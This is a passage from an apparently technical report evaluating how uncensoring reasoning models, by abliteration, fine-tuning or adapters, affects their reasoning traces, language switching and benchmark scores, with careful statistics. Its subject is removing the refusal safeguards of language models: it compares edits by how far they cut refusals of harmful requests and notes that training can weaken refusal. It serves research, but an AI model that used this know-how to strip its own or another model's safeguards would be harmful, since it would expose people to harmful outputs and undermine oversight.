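Loops also distort average trace lengths. On the harmful requests, Abliterlitics found that the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 6,273 characters of reasoning and that the ten edited versions averaged between 6,434 and 11,205. But 58 of the original's responses never reached an answer. At roughly four characters per token, a trace that fills the 8,096-token budget is about 32,000 characters long, so those 58 responses would account for about three quarters of the original's total reasoning text. Medians, with unfinished responses reported separately, would be much more informative.

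Some edits may well shorten responses, as the edit to Qwen3.8-27B discussed earlier apparently did. But that is only one model, and the reduction in length may not have come from the reasoning trace.

### Broken German and stray English

The best-known complaint about language concerns the same edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In the thread that gigascake started, a user asked for a story in German and got confused grammar and nonsensical sentences. When the user objected, the model offered a correction that repeated one of the sentences almost unchanged. The maker replied that the model works mainly in English and Chinese, so weaker German was to be expected, and that the prompts used for the edit were all in English.

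Weak training in German is a plausible explanation. The original model might have written the same story just as badly, but the thread doesn't include its attempt. The maker used English-only prompts, and if they also checked the result in English, damage to German could easily go unnoticed.

A complaint about an ordinary chat model comes closer to comparing an edited model with its original. In *Occasionally mix some English words into the generated text*, kli017 asked an edited Qwen2.5-7B to role-play in Japanese and found English words in some sentences, which had not happened with the original model. kli017 doesn't say how many replies came from each model. Even if the original had produced 20 replies without stray English, its true rate of mixing in English could still be as high as 14%.

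The maker looked for the fault, found what it called garbled text in an English sample, and changed the edit. The sample had two odd symbols in place of the apostrophe in "Here's". The same symbols appear when one program saves a curly apostrophe in a common Chinese text encoding and another reads it in a Western one. The garbled text may therefore have been a file-handling error, unrelated to the English words in Japanese sentences. Still, the maker reported much less garbled text after the change.

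huihui-ai's *Huihui-Qwen3-14B-abliterated-v2* also says that a changed edit eliminated "garbled codes" in a model that does reason. It gives no examples or counts in support.

No one appears to have published rates of language switching before and after uncensoring. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), one of the most careful recent comparisons, covers edited models from five pairs of older and newer releases. It lists refusal, capability and shifts in the output distribution as measures, but not language. The Abliterlitics benchmarks are in English, where a model should be least likely to switch.

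Without such a rate, at least three other causes remain open:

- The original may switch languages anyway, as R1-Zero did and R1 sometimes still does.
- The developer may have trained the model on little text in the user's language.
- The user may be running compressed weights. The person who reported skipped thinking in the 32B model used 8-bit copies of both models.

Fine-tuning that doesn't target refusals can also produce these symptoms. In *Model collapse after SFT*, a user fine-tuned an R1 distillation on ordinary instructions without reasoning traces, and the model then produced empty thinking, repetition and text in other languages.

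Switching languages within a trace isn't always a fault, either. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) studied English-Chinese mixing in unedited models and found more of it on harder questions. The mixing was mainly triggered by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models did better on MATH500 when they were free to mix than when they had to stay in one language. An edited model that switches less might therefore have lost something useful.

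*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that a filter that blocks tokens in the wrong language reduced language confusion in thinking models without hurting their reasoning. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible if the filter mostly blocks mistakes and lets useful switches through.

### A controlled test

One experiment could measure all three faults. The tester would translate a few hundred harmless questions into English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and give each version to the original and edited models several times. To measure skipped thinking, the tester would also need a separate set of politically sensitive questions, because the R1 distillations rarely skip thinking on anything else. Both models should run at full precision with the same template and sampling method, and the tester should save the raw output, including every tag and line break.

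Repeating the test with compressed copies of both models would show how much compression adds. A commenter in *The benchmark of this version* asks for a similar test of an edited Gemma model, because differences in compression "can mask or exaggerate" the effect of the edit.

The measure of skipped thinking is the share of responses with no reasoning before the answer, regardless of what the tags look like. The measure of length is the edited model's trace length divided by the original's, calculated for each question that both models answered.

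Language switches should be counted by line and by word, separately for the trace and the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) measures unintended switching at both levels, which would separate a model that changes to Chinese for a paragraph from one that drops an English word into a Japanese sentence. It also distinguishes these errors from bilingual people's natural mixing of languages. A German answer about software will contain some English words for good reason, so the tester should run the same counts on reference answers written by people.

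The samples would have to be much larger than any in the threads. If the original model switches language by mistake in 2% of responses and the edited model in 4%, the tester needs about 1,140 independent responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

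## What the benchmark drops measure

An edited model can be marked wrong on the robe problem in three ways. It can make a reasoning error and answer four bolts instead of three, run out of tokens before answering, or write "three bolts" when the scoring program accepts only a numeral after a set marker. All three lower the headline score equally, but only the reasoning error shows that the edit removed some ability.

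### Four reasoning models on hard problems

The best evidence for lost ability comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who erased a refusal direction in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They gave the original and edited models three tests that contain nothing to refuse: AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of the original model's score. A 30% drop would lower a score of 60% to 42%.

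The paper plots the individual scores as bars, with error bars of one standard error either way. For a model that gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 3.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 9.1 on AIME. Suppose an edit lowers a model's AIME score from 40% to 28%, a relative fall of 30%. The standard error of the difference is about 12 points, as large as the fall. The same relative fall on GPQA Diamond, from 60% to 42%, would be more than three times its standard error.

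Other groups have found AIME scores just as unstable in practice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on the 2024 problems varied by up to 15% across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) cautions that results can differ even between two sets of five runs.

Each AIME result is weak evidence on its own, but the twelve comparisons together are stronger evidence that the edits lower scores. If the edits had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten or more of the twelve would fall only about 2% of the time.

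Some of the losses could still come from unfinished traces. The researchers report how often traces went unfinished for harmful prompts, and for two versions of the refusal direction, one averaged over all the tokens of the trace and the other over the template text at the end of the prompt.

| Version | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
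| Trace direction erased | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Prompt direction erased | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 39.9% |

The benchmark scores come from models with the trace direction erased, which leave fewer than 5% of traces unfinished. If that rate held on the benchmarks, unfinished traces would explain a drop of a few points at most. But competition problems need far longer traces than most requests do, so a loop has more chances to start. Lost ability is the more likely explanation for the bigger drops, though the paper's figures aren't enough to be sure.

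### Does reasoning share a direction with refusal?

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction and general ability are partly entangled. In the toy case from the start of the report, erasing a direction that mixed danger with uncertainty weakened the model's representation of its own uncertainty, even during arithmetic. A real model might likewise use one direction both to decide whether to refuse and to check its work.

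Another explanation is that the researchers estimated the direction badly. Traces that end in refusal differ from traces that end in compliance in more than the decision to refuse. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compliant traces often open with the model trying to figure something out, while refusing traces open with a remark about what someone is asking. An average over whole traces could therefore pick up the difference between working on a problem and commenting on a request. Erasing that difference would hurt performance on mathematics even if refusal had nothing to do with reasoning. The trace direction and the prompt direction also differ considerably in most cases. The researchers take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal, but it could equally mean that at least one of the two estimates contains a lot besides refusal.

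Erasing any direction at every token may do some harm. The usual check is to erase a random direction, but the appendix with the benchmark results describes no such control. It would be a weak control anyway, because a random direction carries very little of an activation. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.02%, while the direction in the toy case carried 36%. A fairer control would erase a direction unrelated to refusal, such as the difference between activations on cooking and travel prompts, chosen to carry the same share of squared length on ordinary text as the refusal direction.

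The unfinished rates are some evidence that the damage isn't purely generic. In gpt-oss-20b, erasing one direction left 4.1% of traces unfinished, while erasing the other left 39.9%. Those prompts were harmful, however, and a conflict between complying and refusing, which wouldn't arise in mathematics, might have caused the model to loop.

The fall in scores is fairly well established, but a shared direction is only a reasonable guess about the cause.

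### School arithmetic in 23 versions of Gemma 4 E4B

Abliterlitics reports much less damage in its comparison of 23 changed versions of Gemma 4 E4B. With thinking on, 16 of them beat the original on GSM8K, although the accompanying text puts the number at 15. The table below shows the original, three lightly edited versions and two heavily edited ones. The strict and flexible columns show scores for the same responses, marked in two different ways.

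| Version | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 44.0% | 33.8% |
| wwt | 89.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 29.8% |
| nullpo | 88.7% | 89.6% | 83.5% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| abliterix | 87.1% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 43.5% | 30.8% |
| physshell | 66.4% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 33.8% | 34.3% |
| OBLITERATUS | 66.0% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 37.9% |

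The gains are small. The largest is 27 problems out of 1,319, and two versions with identical weights differed by 6. All 23 versions are compared with the same single run of the original, so if that run scored slightly low by chance, they would all look better. If the original had solved 6 more problems, 12 versions would have beaten it instead of 16.

On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, no edited version beat the original, again with thinking on. One version tied and 22 scored lower. The one that tied had gained on arithmetic, but all the others that gained on arithmetic scored lower on IFEval. The shared baseline weakens this result as it does the arithmetic result, but it's hard to argue from these two tests that editing improves reasoning.

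OBLITERATUS is the clearest case of lost ability. It solved 276 fewer GSM8K problems than the original, a drop of 20.9 points. None of its responses were empty, so the loops that explain most of the losses in the larger Gemma 4 12B don't seem to explain this drop. It also lost 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, which was run with thinking off.

### Right answers in the wrong format

Strict matching accepts only a number after the marker "####", which the worked examples in the prompt use. Flexible matching takes the last number in the response. Either can mark a correct answer wrong, as some made-up endings to the robe problem show.

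| End of the response | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| #### 3 | right | right |
| The robe takes 3 bolts. | wrong | right |
| #### 3. That is 2 blue and 1 white. | right | wrong |
| #### 4 | wrong | wrong |

For OBLITERATUS, the loss is 20.9 points under strict matching and about 17 under flexible matching, so roughly 4 points probably came from formatting, and most of the rest came from wrong answers. For physshell, the loss is 20.5 points under strict matching and about 14 under flexible matching. One fine-tuned version loses far more points to formatting than either of these.

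Formatting also accounts for some of the small gains. Under flexible matching, the number of versions that beat the original falls from 16 to 13. The top scorer, wwt's version, used the marker a little more reliably than the original, so its lead drops from 2.0 points to 1.3.

### Answers that a short budget cuts off

A model card that FriendliAI hosts for an edited Qwen3.5-27B shows how a token budget can inflate a gain. The first tests limited each GSM8K response to 256 tokens, the testing program's default. The original scored 34.5% and one edited version scored 60.3%, an apparent gain of 26 points. But the original tended to describe how it would answer before answering, and 53% of its responses hit the limit before reaching the answer marker. With 2,048 tokens, the original scored 83.9% and the edited version 91.5%, a gap of about 8 points.

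The answered-only score wouldn't have fixed this. Under the short budget, the original model finished 47% of its responses and got 34.5% of all the problems right, for an answered-only score of about 73%. That is more than 10 points below its score when it had room to finish. If the finished answers stayed the same in the second round, the model got about 93% of the previously cut-off problems right. The short budget removed problems the model was good at, which is the opposite of what usually happens with loops.

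According to the card, the remaining gain of 7.7 points is genuine, but it may not reflect better arithmetic. Young measured 91.8% for the original Qwen3.5-4B with flexible matching and thinking off, and a model almost seven times as large should not do worse. Yet the original 27-billion-parameter model scored only 75.9% under flexible matching, 8 points below its own strict score. Its flexible score was probably lower because it often wrote the marked answer and then kept going, so that the last number was something else. The tester also ran all the models with weights compressed to 4 bits. Something in this set-up was still lowering the original model's score, and it may have lowered the edited version's score less. When another maker compared an original and an edited Qwen3.8-27B, the edited model's lead disappeared once both had enough tokens.

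### Small losses with reasoning turned off

The broadest set of capability results comes from Young, who made 42 edited versions of five pairs of older and newer models. Young tested each version on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Averaged over the five tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The 4.2-point loss was in an edited OLMo-2-32B. The original model averaged about 66%, so the relative loss was around 6%, which just reaches the low end of the range that Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

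Young ran every test with reasoning disabled. Some of the older original models have no thinking mode, but Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 31B do, and for those models the results cover only answers given without a trace. The models could still show some working in their answers, so the study suggests that short visible reasoning usually survives an edit.

The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that editing harms the trace and spares everything else. Yamaguchi and colleagues used harder problems and different models, and erased a direction measured over the trace. Young used an automated search for edits with few refusals and a low KL divergence, which probably also limited the side effects.

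Edited models with low KL divergence could still lose a lot of capability. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between first-token KL and the change in capability was −0.03. The two largest losses, 21.4 and 8.1 points on average, came from control edits outside the main 42, both with a first-token KL below 0.1.

A measure that covers whole answers did better. Young took the original's answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated, for every token t in them,

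ln P(t) − ln Q(t)

with P for the original and Q for the edited model, as before. The average of this over all the tokens had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability, so models that drifted further along whole answers tended to lose more.

Nearly all of Young's models had a low first-token KL, which makes any correlation harder to see. The Gemma 4 E4B comparison covered a wider range, and the three weight edits with a KL above 0.9 all lost about 20 points on GSM8K. A high KL is therefore a decent warning sign of a benchmark drop.

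### Is school arithmetic too easy?

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) argues that GSM8K is particularly sensitive to damage because one slip in the working can ruin the final answer. This is true of any problem with several steps, and more so of longer ones. Suppose an edit lowers a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 98%, and the model never catches its own mistakes.

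| Steps in the problem | Original | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| 40 | 66.9% | 44.6% | 22.3 points |

The same damage lowers the score by less than 5 points on the short problem and by a third on the long one. Real reasoning models catch some mistakes, which would make these drops smaller unless the edit also damages their ability to check their work.

Young's control edit of Gemma 4 31B suggests that a model can keep its arithmetic score while doing much worse on other tests. The edited model lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, 33.6 on MBPP, 10.4 on IFEval and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro. Given the average loss of 21.4, its GSM8K score must have changed by less than a point, so checking GSM8K alone would not have revealed the damage. Some of the programming loss may be formatting, since a stray line of prose can make a program fail, but that wouldn't easily explain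 the losses on IFEval and MMLU-Pro.

GSM8K can still detect severe damage, as it did with OBLITERATUS and with the loops in Gemma 4 12B. An unchanged GSM8K score rules out a collapse but not the kind of loss that Yamaguchi and colleagues reported. The obvious next step is to run AIME on the Gemma 4 E4B versions that kept their arithmetic scores.

### Multiple-choice tests that skip the trace

Many comparisons of edited models rely on multiple-choice tests in which the model writes nothing. The testing program gives the model a question, reads the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Abliterlitics scored MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond this way.

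If an edit made 40% of a model's traces loop but didn't change the probabilities the model gives A, B, C and D right after the question, the benchmark score would stay the same. The score is calculated from those probabilities, without the model generating a trace.

The multiple-choice test also leaves out the model's reasoning, so it measures much weaker performance than people get when they use the model. The original Gemma 4 E4B scored 44.0% on MMLU-Pro by answer probabilities, while Google reports about 69% with reasoning. Figures in *Enemray* (2026), which describes a version of the model fine-tuned for Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect, also imply about 69% for the original when it works step by step. About 25 points of the model's score therefore depend on reasoning.

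The original model scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An edit therefore has little ability to remove, which helps explain why OBLITERATUS, the weight edit that damaged arithmetic most, scored 4 points (eight questions) higher than the original, a difference well within chance.

The test setup can also lower scores. In an early run, Abliterlitics used a chat template that left the thinking tag open, so the test measured probabilities for the first word of the model's reasoning rather than for an answer. This lowered multiple-choice scores by about 25 points until the tester closed the tag. An undamaged edited model could show the same loss if it came with the wrong template.

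When the model has to write out its choice, the token budget becomes a problem again. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a study of small interventions in Gemma models, dropped the MMLU knowledge test from one comparison because a tight limit on answer length cut off responses that began with an explanation. It checked for side effects on three other tests, with thinking off and 500 questions per test, and found no measurable change. But the intervals were wide, and for the smallest model on one test the interval ran from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.6.

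### Tests that would detect trace damage

A test for trace damage has to run with thinking on, include problems that need long traces, and set a token limit high enough for those traces to finish. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports average response lengths of about 18,000 to 19,000, apparently in tokens, for two small unedited models on AIME 2025. A limit of 2,048 tokens would cut off almost all such responses. *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests a way of making reasoning more efficient, allows 32,768 tokens on most of its benchmarks. It scores only the visible answer and gives zero when the trace doesn't finish. That is a sound headline score if the report also gives the share of traces that don't finish.

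Small competitions can serve as benchmarks if models attempt each problem several times. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation* averages eight attempts at each problem over four contests. When the researchers repeated this with three different seeds, each model's overall average varied by no more than 1.3 points. Losses at the upper end of the range that Yamaguchi and colleagues found would clearly exceed that variation. An unusually hard set of problems couldn't favour either the original or the edited model, because both would face the same problems.

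The tester should then take every problem that the original got right and the edited model got wrong, and sort the failures:

- If no answer appeared, rerun the problem with a larger budget. A model that was making slow progress will often finish, while one in a loop won't.
- If the answer was correct but the program missed it, count it as a formatting failure. A person should read a sample, because strict and flexible matching can both be wrong.
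- If the model finished and gave a wrong answer, count it as possible lost ability. Some of these will be ordinary bad luck, so the tester also needs the number of problems that went the other way.

Empty responses need to be checked separately. In the Gemma 4 E4B tests, 108 of 400 requests to the original model came back empty because of connection failures that the server reported as successes.

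Swapping traces between the original and edited models would help locate the damage behind wrong answers. The tester gives each model the other's finished trace and asks for the answer. If the edited model answers correctly from the original's traces, but the original answers wrongly from the edited model's traces, the fault lies in the reasoning. If the edited model fails even when given a sound trace, the edit has damaged the step from trace to answer. Running the same comparison on a model with an unrelated direction erased, matched for size, would show how much of either fault is related to refusal.

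## Damage from fine-tuning compared with damage from weight edits

Fine-tuning can damage a trace in a way that abliteration can't, because it trains the model to reproduce example responses, including features nobody meant to teach. If the examples have no traces, the model can learn to skip thinking. If another model wrote the traces, the fine-tuned model can adopt that model's habits in place of its own.

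The first effect follows from how training scores an example. At each token the penalty is

loss = −ln P(token)

where P is the probability the model gave to the token in the example. Suppose an example has an empty thinking block, but the model would almost always have started reasoning there, so it gives an immediate closing tag a probability of 0.001. The loss at that tag is 6.9. A word in the answer with a probability of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36. Closing the trace straight away is therefore one of the strongest lessons in the example, and every other example repeats it.

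### Training on answers without traces

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured how fine-tuning affects reasoning traces in four models whose refusals had not been removed. They fine-tuned each model on 2,674 chemistry questions with answers that included explanations but no reasoning traces. They counted how many responses had a valid trace, meaning one that was complete, not empty, and separable from the answer.

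The researchers tried four versions of the training examples. The first left out the thinking tags, and the second included an empty thinking block. The third also had the empty block, but the training loss covered only the answer. The fourth added traces that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing each question and its answer. Each cell below gives the share of valid traces on chemistry questions, then on GSM8K.

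| Training examples | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Nemotron-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73% / 98% | 57% / 94% | 73% / 100% | 84% / 100% |
| No tags | 0% / 96% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 99% | 59% / 45% |
| Empty block | 0% / 60% | 71% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 62% / 80% |
| Empty block, only answer scored | 83% / 100% | 54% / 99% | 82% / 100% | 71% / 53% |
| GPT-5-mini's traces | 99% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 24% / 22% |

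Qwen3-8B stopped writing traces for chemistry questions entirely, but its chemistry accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1% with the empty-block examples, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss the loss of traces.

Training that scores only the answer rewards the model neither for keeping its trace nor for dropping it. In three of the four models, traces stayed about as intact as in the original. Olmo-3-7B was the exception, losing almost half its valid traces on GSM8K.

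Traces mostly disappeared on the kind of question the training covered. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics with empty blocks instead, it stopped writing valid traces on GSM8K but kept many more on programming problems. A model fine-tuned to answer requests it used to refuse might stop thinking on those requests but still reason normally about arithmetic. Most published comparisons of uncensored models measure reasoning on GSM8K, where this damage wouldn't show.

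### Skipped traces and traces that stop early

A missing trace doesn't always cost accuracy. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score fell from 95.3% to 79.5%. It wrote a valid trace for 60.2% of the problems and got 98.4% of those right. Another 21.7% of its traces were empty, and 18.2% were incomplete. If the incomplete ones produced no correct answers, the accuracy on problems with an empty trace was

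(79.5 − 0.602 × 98.4) / 21.7 ≈ 93%

The model did nearly as well when it skipped the reasoning trace, though it may have done so mainly on easier problems. Almost all of the drop in performance came from traces that it started but didn't finish.

Olmo-3-7B left even more traces incomplete. After training on examples without tags, 55% of its GSM8K traces were incomplete, but only 0.4% of responses reached the token limit. In the rest of the incomplete traces, the model ended its response before closing the trace instead of looping. An unfinished rate that counts only responses at the limit would miss nearly all the incomplete traces. On chemistry questions, though, most of them ran to the limit.

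The early stops might come from a mismatch between Olmo's template and the training examples. The template supplies the opening tag, but the examples had no tags, so the model may have written its answer directly after the opening tag and stopped. The scoring program would then find no answer outside the trace. This can't be the whole explanation, because the examples with GPT-5-mini's traces included closing tags and made the problem worse. Twist and colleagues suggest that the new training may have interacted badly with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this.

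*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in the same Olmo model. After fine-tuning on medical questions with no reasoning traces, the model's accuracy on that task fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The paper interprets the shorter responses as a collapse in reasoning depth. Responses that end inside the trace could also cause both drops, so it would help to know how many traces were complete.

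A trace can also keep its form while the reasoning gets worse. After fine-tuning on the empty-block examples, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. After fine-tuning on GPT-5-mini's traces, accuracy fell to 68.4%. Judged only by the number of valid traces, the model would have seemed to improve.

### Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 4 E4B

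The Abliterlitics comparison of Gemma 4 E4B includes four models with extensive fine-tuning. Deckard is an edited model later tuned for role-play, and deckard-expresso is a related model. The other two have had no abliteration. One was trained on 2,300 reasoning examples from Anthropic's Claude and the other on traces from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table adds two models with only weight edits, light in one and heavy in the other.

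| Version | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | MMLU-Pro | Responses cut off (of 400) | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 88.0% | 44.0% | 0 | – |
| Light edit (heretic) | 88.2% | 89.2% | 43.4% | 1 | 0.002 |
| Heavy edit (OBLITERATUS) | 66.0% | 71.0% | 32.4% | 39 | 1.102 |
| deckard | 80.2% | 85.5% | 38.3% | 50 | 0.022 |
| deckard-expresso | 60.4% | 81.0% | 32.8% | 90 | 0.052 |
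| Claude traces | 69.8% | 73.4% | 31.6% | 45 | 0.074 |
| Gemini traces | 83.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 4 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage in deckard. Deckard's weight edit used a method from the same family as the light edit in the table, and the models with only that kind of edit kept their arithmetic scores. This is an inference from those models, because nobody tested deckard between its edit and its fine-tuning.

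Deckard-expresso has the lowest strict score, but much of its drop comes from formatting. Under flexible matching, it scores 7.0 points below the original model. The model trained on Claude's traces scores 14.6 points below, so its arithmetic declined more.

The Claude-trained model shows that fine-tuning can do about as much damage as a heavy edit, even when it isn't meant to remove refusals. Abliterlitics says the training overwrote Gemma's own reasoning with Claude's. That may explain part of the damage, but the model also lost 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, where it wrote no trace, so the damage went beyond its reasoning habits. It also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests than the original. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that training on harmless reasoning tasks can weaken refusal by leading models to reason their way out of it in the trace.

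Most of deckard's 50 cut-off responses were probably cut off in the answer, after the trace had closed, although they look like thinking loops. They come from the test with 400 harmful requests, where a trace that used the whole token budget would be about 32,000 characters long. Fifty such traces would contain 1.6 million characters, but all 400 of deckard's traces together contained about 855,000. Abliterlitics also recorded no empty responses from this model. A model tuned on role-play may write very long answers, or it may have become worse at ending them.

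The same calculation applies to deckard-expresso and the Claude-trained model. None of the four fine-tuned models gave an empty response on GSM8K either. Their low scores are good evidence that fine-tuning damaged their abilities, but they don't show that it made the traces loop.

First-token KL barely reflected this damage. The Claude-trained model's KL was 0.074, which Abliterlitics rates "very good", but the model lost 17.1 points under strict matching. Among the weight-edited models, only those with a KL above 0.9 lost that much.

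Training on another model's traces doesn't always cause this much harm. The Gemini-trained model lost only 3.6 points on GSM8K and had 4 responses cut off. In Twist and colleagues' experiments, three models trained on GPT-5-mini's traces still produced almost entirely valid traces, but most of the fourth model's traces were invalid. Abliterlitics attributes the difference between the Gemma models to their training data, since the same blocks of weights changed in all four, but the amount and intensity of training could also matter.

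### Two adapters that left the trace almost intact

In the Gemma 4 12B comparison, the two models fine-tuned with adapters (small add-ons to the original model) did much better than the weight-edited ones. With thinking on, one left 113 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems unfinished (8.6%) and the other left 110 (8.3%), compared with 100 (7.6%) for the original. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the problems they answered, their accuracy was 88.7% and 88.9%, compared with 88.7% for the original.

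One of the two adapters refused 82 of the 400 harmful requests, while the original model refused 316. Abliterlitics seems to have turned thinking on explicitly for this adapter's refusal test and left the original on its template's default, so part of the gap may come from the template. The adapter still clearly removed many refusals without making the arithmetic traces much less reliable, whereas four of the ten weight edits in the same comparison made them much less reliable.

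Small adapters aren't safe just because they are small. Twist and colleagues also trained adapters, though larger ones, and theirs wiped out traces. A more likely reason the Gemma adapters did less damage is that their makers trained the model on its own outputs. According to a note from the adapters' author, which Abliterlitics prints, the model writes a response and a teacher model corrects the token probabilities along the way. The model therefore practises on text it would actually write, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it has to reproduce someone else's text from beginning to end.

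Shenfeld and colleagues compared this kind of training, which they call self-distillation, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical data. Their teacher was the same Olmo model with an example answer added to its prompt. The example helped the teacher answer well, but the teacher still reasoned in its usual style.

| Olmo-3-7B on medical questions | Accuracy | Average response |
|---|---|---|
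| Original | 31.2% | 4,612 tokens |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 3,273 tokens |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 tokens |

Self-distillation kept most of the original model's response length and raised its accuracy. In a separate test with a chat model, the teacher's outputs were also closer to the original's than an ordinarily fine-tuned model's were, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26. Less drift is a plausible reason for less damage, although the earlier results on first-token KL are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

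The training method is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the Gemma adapters' results. Both adapters came from one maker, and nobody trained an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model on the same requests. A much better comparison would remove refusals from one reasoning model by editing, by ordinary fine-tuning and by self-distillation, reducing refusals to the same level each time. No such experiment seems to have been published.

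Fine-tuning can also look harmless if its changes were lost before testing. The maker also released the adapters as merged models, with their changes added to the original model's weights. Those changes averaged less than 0.1% of the weights' size, while the 16-bit number format rounds in steps of about 0.8%. Abliterlitics found that merging rounded most of the changes away, so it tested the adapters separately. The merged models would produce healthy traces mainly because they are nearly identical to the original.

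### R1 1776 and what compression undid

The best-known fine-tuned uncensored model is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions about topics that China censors. Perplexity says it identified about 300 censored topics, built a multilingual detector for them, and used it to collect 40,000 user prompts that had led to censored responses (The Decoder, *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*).

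The training data apparently included reasoning traces. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned responses was one of its biggest difficulties, and The Decoder notes that the company didn't disclose where the answers and reasoning chains came from. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model was trained on reasoning in its own style or a different one.

Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the model performed on par with R1 on several benchmarks and concludes that the retraining "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". Perplexity tested for remaining censorship with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, judged by human annotators and language models. Matching benchmark scores would rule out a large loss of ability, but they are weaker evidence that the traces are undamaged, since Qwen3-8B's chemistry score went up as its traces disappeared.

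*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* independently tested two copies of a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, one at full precision and one with its weights compressed to 8 bits. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy did not refuse, a problem that Perplexity's own evaluation had missed. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the full-precision copy wrote a trace and answered, while the compressed copy left its thinking block empty and refused.

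This affected users of Perplexity's public service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

The empty trace was most likely a return to the behaviour of the original 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation, which also skips its trace on these subjects. If the retraining changed the weights only slightly, rounding them to 8 bits could have erased enough of the change to restore that behaviour, much as merging erased the Gemma adapters. The researchers didn't compare the weights to check this, so the rounding explanation is a guess. They also tested refusals and not mathematics, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Perplexity's claim about reasoning.

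A user, Foster, reported some of the same problems with another uncensored R1 distillation in *Concerns about grand "Uncensored" claims & issues with missing ‹think› tag sometimes*. Foster ran an 8-bit copy and found that most responses lacked the opening thinking tag but still contained the reasoning. The model also still refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, and Foster wondered whether compression had undone the uncensoring.

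The maker had tested only the full-precision model, where the tags appeared. The maker later agreed that the compressed copies refused more often, but found that the full-precision model also refused the Tiananmen question. The maker had uncensored the model mostly by abliteration, then removed two of its layers, and finally fine-tuned it on a small role-play set with no mathematical reasoning. Any of these steps, the compression, or the program's template could have disturbed the tags. Another user in the thread suspected training data without traces. The results from Twist and colleagues make that plausible, but a single thread about a model with so many changes can't confirm it.

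### Can further training repair a damaged trace?

The role-play tuning of that R1 distillation was meant to repair damage from the weight edit and the removal of layers. The maker reports no measurements of the traces before and after the tuning, so we can't tell whether it helped. It seems a poor choice, because training on examples without reasoning can suppress traces even in an undamaged model.

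In the successes they report, Twist and colleagues prevented damage by changing how training treated the trace from the start. They didn't try to restore a model that had already stopped thinking. Their results with GPT-5-mini's traces suggest that examples with complete traces could help some models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, went from writing valid traces for 57% of the chemistry questions to 98%. But its GSM8K accuracy fell during the same training, and Olmo-3-7B got worse on both measures, so judging a repair only by the number of valid traces could be misleading.

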